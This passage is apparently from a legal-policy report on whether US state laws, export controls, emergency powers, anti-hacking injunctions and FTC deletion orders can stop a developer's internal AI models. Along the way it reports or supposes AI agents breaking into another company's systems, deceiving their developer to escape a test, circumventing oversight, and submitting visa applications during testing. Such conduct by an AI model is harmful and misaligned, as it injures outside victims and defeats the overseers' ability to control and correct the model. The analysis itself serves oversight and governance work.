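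The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evade control. A model can create such a risk without leaving the company, because the definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of it. The law therefore imposes three duties that apply to internal models.

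- A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight, and how it secures unreleased weights.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk.
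- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the report must indicate whether the incident involved internal use.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new model when it deploys the model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model used only inside the company.

The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively", which could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, or how far they rely on its output. The duty to manage risk from internal use has no such threshold, which narrows the gap. But the review is the nearest thing in SB 53 to a checkpoint before internal use, and each company can decide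 for itself when its use is extensive enough to require one.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats most of California's provisions, including the definition of "deploy" and the undefined "extensively". But under the final text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and the state must agree to any schedule for summaries that isn't quarterly. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois law follows the same pattern and adds independent audits. Both states shorten the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours.

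These thresholds leave a gap for a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue. It is not a large developer unless its affiliates earn enough, so it does not owe the state a framework or summaries. It must still report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. Such a company could use a very capable model solely for its own research and face no fine under any of the three laws. The laws can apply to a model that is not on the market, but the revenue test partly limits them to developers that sell something.

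### Who enforces them

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for filings | Attorney general; emergency management agency for filings |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing filing | The same as New York |
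| Power to stop a model | None | None, but no large developer may operate a model without a filing | The same as New York |

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, California's fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of 3 percent or more. A single fine would hardly affect larger developers, although an attorney general could allege several violations at once.

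SB 53 allows injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that those employees can sue the company themselves. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits.

### The ban that New York removed

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025 with a much stronger rule, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek an injunction as well as fines of up to $30 million. The bill's definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The ban could therefore have covered a coding assistant used only inside the company.

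Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

The amendment repealed the whole original article, and its replacement contains neither the ban nor the express power to seek an injunction. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes much of the new text as copied from California's law, with some of the original provisions kept.

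Section 1428 of the new text contains a narrower prohibition. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the state's costs. Illinois has the same rule. The words "develop" and "operate" cover internal models, and no other provision in the three laws makes running one unlawful. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Neither law lets the state reject a statement because a model is dangerous, and a company that had failed to file could make its use lawful again by filing.

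### Could an attorney general get an injunction anyway?

All three laws leave existing remedies in place, so an attorney general could combine them with general powers against unlawful business conduct.

**In California**, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Because the section covers "unlawful" practices, a breach of another statute can count as unfair competition, and a court can order the company to stop. If the invented company promises in its framework to do a risk review before a new model goes to all staff, and managers skip it, the company has broken SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework. The attorney general could ask a court to keep the coding assistant offline until the company has done the review.

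The attorney general has the better argument that SB 53 does not block an unfair competition claim. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks such a claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does neither, and its rule that "only" the attorney general may sue concerns the civil penalty. The company would argue that California chose transparency over control, because the legislature's findings state an aim to "create more transparency" and Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have allowed injunctions and required developers to be able to shut a model down.

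A more serious weakness is that the company writes the framework. SB 53 lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no level of risk at which a developer must halt. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that makes specific promises is therefore more exposed to an injunction than one that makes vague promises, and any injunction might last only until the company complied or rewrote the promise.

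The attorney general could avoid the framework by arguing that the use is "unfair". California courts have not settled the test for unfairness, but some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness. A court might accept the argument if internal agents had already broken into other companies' systems, but would probably be reluctant to accept it based on a forecast that they would.

**In New York**, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general act against repeated or persistent illegality in business. The court can issue an order "enjoining the continuance of such business activity", which is unusually broad wording. If a large developer refused to file its disclosure statement and kept running a model in the state, the attorney general would have a strong case for stopping the model. A single missed review would be a weaker basis because the illegality must be repeated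 or persistent.

**In Illinois**, the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act also provides for injunctions, but it applies to trade or commerce. The Act defines that mainly as the advertising, sale and distribution of goods and services, and a developer could argue that its internal use of agents is none of these. The attorney general would probably have a stronger case under public nuisance law.

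### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. Unlike most recall powers, nuisance law does not require that a product has been supplied to anyone. A factory that poisons a river can be a nuisance even if it never sells anything.

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned mine and remove the waste. The feared explosion and leaks had not yet happened, and the state's environmental agency had issued permits for the site, but the court held that evidence of highly probable serious harm was enough. One judge wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is very severe. An attorney general would make the same argument about a frontier model.

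Governments have also had difficulty winning nuisance cases over products that the defendant had already supplied to others. In 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's claim against gun makers and dealers, partly because criminals outside their control had caused the harm. The developer of an internal model keeps control of it, so it could not use that defence.

The difficulty is proving the danger. In *Wilsonville*, experts could examine the soil, the mine and the chemicals. METR's spring finding on small rogue deployments falls well short of showing a high probability of serious harm. A nuisance claim would be much more realistic if a developer's agents had attacked outsiders and the developer had continued without fixing the cause. Even then, a judge would probably order safeguards before considering a complete halt.

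### Facts that the state does not have

An attorney general also has to know what a company is doing. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator normally decides whether the law covers an activity before it demands information, checks compliance and enforces. To decide that for an internal model, it needs to know the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities and how staff use it. But it may have no right to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

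Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, raises a similar objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It expects enforcement in California to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The problem is less severe for an attorney general than for a new specialist agency. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas before filing a suit, and New York's has a similar power under section 63(12). The US Supreme Court held in *Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or even to assure itself that it is not. California courts have taken the same approach to state investigations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are obvious targets for a subpoena because they have released models. The state has fairly clear legal authority to issue one, and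 the main difficulty is knowing what to ask for. The problem is much harder to overcome when a company has released nothing.

The state laws supply some of the missing facts in four ways.

The quarterly summaries give a state information about internal use, but they contain the company's conclusions and none of the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be a very different system, but if the company considers each change minor, nothing requires a report before the next quarterly summary. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. SB 53 lets the office pass on incident reports and reports from staff but does not mention the summaries. In New York, the office that receives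 the summaries may share them with other authorities and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

California's incident reporting rules may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which Herbosch and Bastians concluded was reportable under the AI Act. The attack caused no known deaths and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage, so it would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

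The New York and Illinois registration filings give each state a list of large developers, which California lacks. Kwon and Casper object that the list does not show which internal systems a developer runs. New York could fix this without new legislation, because the filing must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can adopt rules that require additional reports. The office could ask each developer to list its unreleased frontier models and what it uses them for. The Illinois agency has a similar power over the contents of its filing. Neither state is known to have done this.

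**Whistleblowers.** California and Illinois prohibit a developer from silencing or punishing staff who disclose a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Both states also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only uses the coding assistant would have to rely on the state's ordinary whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no such whistleblower provision. A knowledgeable employee is probably an attorney general's best source, because they can identify the model and the document to ask for, but the state cannot count on anyone coming forward.

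### What audits would add

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read the material on site and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports any material failure to comply and assesses the company's internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audit requirement as the most significant difference from the California and New York laws.

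The audit could reveal the breach an attorney general needs to get an injunction, such as staff using a model for months without the promised review. But auditors check whether the company follows the Act and its own framework. They do not decide whether a model is safe enough to run, and they cannot stop its use. The state receives a redacted copy, and the Act allows the same redactions if the state asks to see the report itself. An attorney general would probably need a subpoena to see the redacted parts.

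California went less far in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI models. The agency will be able to suspend or remove an organisation that proves incompetent or biased, but it gains no power over developers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, covered only audits that another state law already required, and SB 53 requires none.

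Neither of these laws can stop an internal model. They matter mostly for later legislation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". One provision of SB 813 might matter sooner. Under it, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model. A developer could use a good audit to resist an injunction.

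Auditors may find it hard to be independent of developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor who needs a developer's models to examine that developer's agents is not fully independent, even if nobody pays for a favourable result.

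### Uses A, B and C

The hypothetical company is in California, so SB 53 applies if its model and revenue exceed the thresholds. New York's law would apply only if someone, such as an engineer working from home in Brooklyn, developed or operated the model partly in that state. Illinois's filing rule has a similar limit.

**Use A**, the coding assistant for all staff, is extensive internal use on any sensible reading. The company must review the risks before the use starts and include them in its summaries. SB 53 has no clause limiting it to use within California, so the framework should cover the engineers in Dublin as well. If the company broke its framework, a California court could order it to cut off access everywhere, since the court would have authority over the company.

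For **Use B**, the research agents, these laws have their greatest advantage over the AI Act. The people, the servers and the company are all in California, and the framework must expressly address models that circumvent oversight. An unfair competition injunction prohibits a practice, so a court could forbid the company to run any research agents without the safeguards its framework promises. An order that named a single model would leave researchers free to switch to another, as OpenAI's did in August. The company could still try to weaken the framework first, though it would have to publish its reasons. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, which could matter if the agents did government work.

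**Use C**, the test version, is less clearly covered, because the duty to manage internal risk refers to "use" and nobody relies on the model yet. But the framework must still explain how the company tests any frontier model for dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased weights. The definition of a critical safety incident excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If the agents deceived their developer to escape from a test of something else, such as hacking skills, the company might have to report it, but only if the escape showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. To halt the tests, the attorney general would need to show that the company broke a promise about how it runs them, or have evidence strong enough for a nuisance claim. A November 2026 proposal would give California a shutdown power, but it is not yet law.

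## Can the US federal government halt an internal model today?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the licensing rules for goods and technology that leave the country, to make Anthropic switch off two frontier models. No US state has made a developer do this. Export controls can restrict a developer's own staff only if they are foreign nationals or work abroad. No other federal law in force clearly lets an official stop a company in California from using its own model.

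### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as an "is-informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

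Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic transferred its Mythos or Fable models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered many people who live and work in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that they included its employees.

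Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). He gave no facts in support. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the company's account alongside a different one from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model.

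Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. Commerce then relaxed the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the third.

| Letter | Foreign persons outside Anthropic | Anthropic's foreign-national staff |
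|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models |
| 26 June | No licence for Mythos 5 at approved organisations; Fable 5 unchanged | No licence for Mythos 5; Fable 5 unchanged |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

According to DW, Anthropic agreed before the last letter to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. It restored access on 1 July.

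On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's own staff, which he would not have needed to do unless he thought he had restricted them. So for two weeks the department treated a developer's internal use of Mythos 5 as something it could license. The text of the order left American staff free to keep using both models. It is unclear whether they did, because Anthropic wrote only about "customers" and "users", and no known public account settles it.

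### How export law reaches inside a company

Under section 734.13 of the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, a developer in San Francisco that gives the weights of a controlled model to an Indian engineer on a work visa counts as exporting them to India.

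The answer then depends on what counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes employees who handle the weights, to whom the company probably does release technology, from people who only type requests and read the replies, and who never see the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS has said that potential access is not a release, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it treated the remote use of software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

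Commerce could reply that people who can question a model often enough can copy much of its ability into their own model, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers this with the rules on ordinary software, which exclude object code, the machine-readable version of a program, from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that a particular answer from a model, such as working code for a cyberattack, might itself be controlled, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But Lutnick's letter was about the models, and he did not identify any such answers.

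Within a company, this makes the government's case strong for researchers who work directly on the weights and weak for a programmer who only uses a coding assistant. Even for those researchers, a developer could argue that the weights are more like object code than technology because they are billions of unreadable numbers.

An internal model is more exposed than Fable 5 was on one point. The regulations exempt software that a company has already made widely available, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence. A developer cannot claim that exemption for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

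### The rules on model weights

The US government currently enforces no general licensing rule for model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most capable closed models to the export control list. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce now restricts a model only by writing to the model's developer.

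BIS could adopt a general rule again fairly quickly. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category in the control list for technologies that BIS wants to control but has not yet classified. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. If BIS listed frontier weights there, every developer would need licences for foreign staff who handle them.

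Both legal grounds for the June letter have weaknesses. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations concerns military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, so it is a weak basis for requiring a licence for a Canadian or Japanese engineer. The other ground, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and mentions informing a person that a licence is required. However, it also provides for interagency consultation and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, on what authority it had skipped it. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had undergone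 no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. No ruling on that argument is known, and Commerce removed the restriction a week later. Future challengers will also struggle to get a quick ruling, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies. They must instead show that Commerce acted outside its powers or against the Constitution.

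### Why American staff may escape

The 2018 Act covers exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers". It defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within the same foreign country. An American engineer in California who runs a model on a server in California does none of these three things.

Another part of the Act lets Commerce regulate what Americans themselves do, wherever they are, but only activities related to matters such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services. Using agents to write code or design training runs is not one of these activities.

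Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because it could not tell which customers were foreign. An employer does know which of its staff are foreign, since US law requires it to check each employee's right to work. A developer could therefore obey an export order against an internal model by cutting off the staff the order covers and leaving the model running for everyone else. This makes such an order much weaker against an internal model than against a public one.

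An export control on weights could still hurt a developer. Rozenshtein warns that it would bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and over time would make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to negotiate. Commerce can attach conditions to the licences it grants, so it might allow foreign staff back only if the developer accepted tighter monitoring of its agents. Such conditions would come closer to supervising internal use than the export rules alone do, but a developer prepared to work with only American staff could refuse them.

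### The emergency economic powers act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then block or regulate many kinds of dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. These dealings include "use", which export law lacks.

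The foreign element is the weak point in the president's case. Research agents that escape a Californian company's control are a domestic danger. A president might argue that the real threat is a foreign government stealing the weights, and courts seldom question the declaration of an emergency, but he would still have to find a foreign interest in the model. The Treasury interprets "interest" broadly, so foreign shareholders in the developer might supply one. But that theory would let the president control almost any large American company's internal work, and a court would probably resist it.

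The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds IEEPA a weaker alternative basis for the June order than the export rules. One reason is the Berman Amendment, which forbids the president to use IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials". Federal courts relied on that amendment in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. It would matter less for a model that never leaves the company, because it protects the import and export of information, not a company's private use of it. The company's main defence would then rest on IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest.

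### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make industry supply what the military needed. The president may require companies to put defence orders first, and may allocate materials, services and facilities as he considers necessary "to promote the national defense". Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

The allocation power gives the government its best argument. Commerce's regulations under the Act allow directives that require a company to take or refrain from certain actions, so an official might order a developer to reserve its computing clusters for defence work. This would slow every other project on those clusters. But it would be an awkward way to stop a dangerous model, because allocations are meant to direct scarce resources to something the government wants made, and here it would only want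 work to stop. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. Disobedience carries a criminal penalty of at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, although the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

President Trump reportedly declined in June to rule out using the Act against Anthropic. The evidence is thin. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) relays the report from Reuters, and it also wrongly describes the models as back in service by 19 June, well before Anthropic restored them.

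The Act's power to collect information is more useful. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report to the government on the training, security and testing of their most powerful models, whether or not they planned to sell them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could reinstate the requirement without new legislation, and officials who wanted to restrict an internal model would then at least know that the model existed.

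### Injunctions against computer crime

In 2011 the Justice Department sued the unknown operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that stole banking passwords. A federal court in Connecticut allowed the government to replace the botnet's control servers with its own, which sent the infected machines a command to stop the malware. The department relied on section 1345 of the federal criminal code, which lets it seek an injunction against people who are committing or about to commit certain frauds, and section 2521, which does the same for illegal interception of communications. It has since used the same statutes against other botnets.

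This looks promising against a group of agents that breaks into other companies, since it requires neither a sale nor an export, and the court can act before trial to prevent continuing and substantial injury. But both sections depend on particular crimes that require a guilty state of mind. The operators of Coreflood meant to steal, whereas on the available evidence nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, and an AI system is not a person who can form a criminal intent. The federal anti-hacking law, which is not on section 1345's list, also requires intentional access. A victim can sue under it for an injunction, but must still show that the company broke the law. Legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI safety* say more broadly that anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind.

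The argument would be stronger if a company kept running agents after it knew they were breaking into other people's systems, because intent would be easier to infer and an injunction would protect identifiable victims. But the injunction would come only after a first attack. Unlike botnet operators, the company would also appear in court with good lawyers, and it could probably satisfy the court by repairing its safeguards.

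The crimes section 1345 covers include false statements to the government. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports a State Department spokesman's account of an Anthropic model submitting visa applications during testing, an incident that prompted the first "action" by the White House's new Super Intelligence task force. If the applications contained false statements, the government would still have to show that a person knowingly made them.

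### Conditions in government contracts

A federal agency can write almost any lawful condition into a contract, including limits on how a supplier uses its own models. No contract with such a limit is publicly known. In the best-documented dispute, the Pentagon sought fewer restrictions, insisting on the right to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes" under a deal worth roughly $200 million (Fortune, 2026). When the two sides fell out, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

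Contract conditions bind only developers that agree to them, and a developer that dislikes a condition can decline the contract. The standard clause that lets an official order a contractor to stop work applies only to work under the contract, so it would not cover a company's own research. Excluding a company from future business is a stronger threat, but the government has already carried out most of that threat against Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has ruled out the company's return (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

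### What officials say they can do

Officials speak more confidently about their powers than these laws justify. Michael is also vice chair of the Super Intelligence task force, which Trump set up in October. He vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). Kessler had told Congress much the same in July, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure in the president's June executive order. That procedure invites developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Both the procedure and Kessler's word "dissemination" concern models leaving the company.

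On 4 November Michael promised that the task force would list all the laws that apply to AI companies "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. No such list is known to have appeared by early December. The other vice chair, Scott Kupor, has mostly described enforcing existing law. He mentions product liability, corporate responsibility and outside audits that officials could verify in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases. One of its leaders said the department would use its legal tools as a deterrent and press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The department's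 task force received no new powers, but it does not need any to press companies in this way.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, sees a warning in Michael's claim that the government has a wide range of tools. It objects that no statute or published threshold limits when the executive may act against a model, that officials need not publish their reasons, and that a company has no appeal. A president could therefore punish a developer for its political views and cite safety as the reason. Cato is right about the missing criteria, since Lutnick did not say what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted and reserved the right to change the order's scope later.

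Its claim that nothing in statute binds the executive goes too far. Commerce had to present its order as an export control, and a customer sued, arguing that it was not one. The limits on what counts as an "export" would protect the internal use of a model by American staff. Those limits help a company less if it complies before a court rules, as Anthropic did within hours.

### The White House accord

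On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to having internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because these commitments concern how a company governs itself, they could in principle improve supervision of models it never releases.

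The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). None of the reported commitments is a promise to halt a model, and developers that did not sign the accord made no commitments under it. Cato adds that it is unclear who in government is responsible for checking that the companies keep their commitments. If a signatory misled the public about its controls, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception, but this would be an ordinary consumer protection case. *United States*, an overview published in late November by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer, describes federal policy as still largely voluntary, with the bills that would allow shutdowns not yet law.

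### An export order against the invented company

Suppose Commerce sent the Californian developer a letter like Anthropic's, naming its unreleased model.

The order would most disrupt **Use A**, the coding assistant for all staff. The company would have to cut off foreign nationals in California and everyone in Dublin, because access from abroad is an export. Its American staff in California could keep using the assistant. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that indirect access can count too, for example when an internal tool automatically passes a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. The company would have a good argument that using an assistant is not a release of technology, but it could test that argument only by risking prosecution.

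In **Use B**, the research agents in California, the export rules most clearly cover the foreign researchers who handle the weights. The company could transfer their work to American colleagues and keep the agents running. But if the agents escaped and copied the weights to a server abroad, the company might have made an unlicensed export, and civil penalties under export law do not depend on intent. The letter would thus give the company a reason to contain its agents, but it would not entitle Commerce to switch them off.

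**Use C**, the test version under evaluation, involves fewer people, so the company could more easily restrict it to American staff. The government might also not know the version existed, because its voluntary testing procedure begins shortly before release, and an is-informed letter has to identify what it restricts. After an attack on outsiders, officials would know which model to name. If the company then repeated the same test without fixing the test's isolation, the Justice Department would have its best chance of an injunction.

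## Can privacy, consumer or copyright law force a developer to delete an internal model?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made at least four companies destroy algorithms or models. One of them, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, used the technology only in its own business.

These laws can apply to an unreleased model because a company can break them before it has a product. It breaks privacy law when it collects or uses personal data unlawfully, and copyright law when it copies a work without permission. Under consumer law, the FTC must show that the company misled people or unfairly injured them, and a company can do either without selling the model. Whether an authority can order deletion therefore depends little on how dangerous the model is. A weight-loss app may have to destroy a harmless algorithm if it was trained on unlawfully collected data.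 If a developer's agents attack other companies but were trained entirely on licensed data, these laws may give no grounds for deleting the model.

### Four orders to destroy

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC used it against three of the companies below and enforced the federal children's online privacy rule against the fourth.

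| Company | What it did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy | How the order came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Obtained Facebook data by falsely promising not to collect anything identifiable | The data, and any algorithms or equations that originated from it | Default; the bankrupt company did not contest the case |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Photos from closed accounts, face data without consent, and models built with users' biometric data | Settlement, without admitting the allegations |
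| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models or algorithms built with it | Settlement approved by a court, with a $1.5 million penalty |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards against false matches | Photos and videos, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them | Settlement approved by a court, with a five-year ban on use |

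In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Noah Phillips writes that Cambridge Analytica and its partners paid people a few dollars to answer a personality survey and share their Facebook "likes". The developer, Aleksandr Kogan, used the answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone, then applied it to the participants' Facebook friends, whose data the app had also collected. The project gathered data on 50 to 65 million friends. Half the participants had at first refused access, so the survey told them it would not download identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs.

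The FTC's *Final Order* gave the company ten days to destroy the data and everything derived from it, and permanently barred it from "receiving any benefit" from either. Only Kogan and the chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled. The company never replied to the complaint, although the law firm Mintz (2024) calls the order a settlement.

The Everalbum case set the pattern for later orders. The FTC alleged that the company said it would apply face recognition only if users switched it on, when it was on by default and some users could not turn it off (Akin Gump, *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*). The company also used its face recognition technology in a business that served government customers, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard technology law journal. Deleting the photos alone would have left Everalbum with its models, the more valuable asset. The FTC's *Agreement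 Containing Consent Order* therefore covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information of the app's users. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy them and had to confirm this in a sworn statement. Earlier FTC orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data, according to the law firm Weil (2021).

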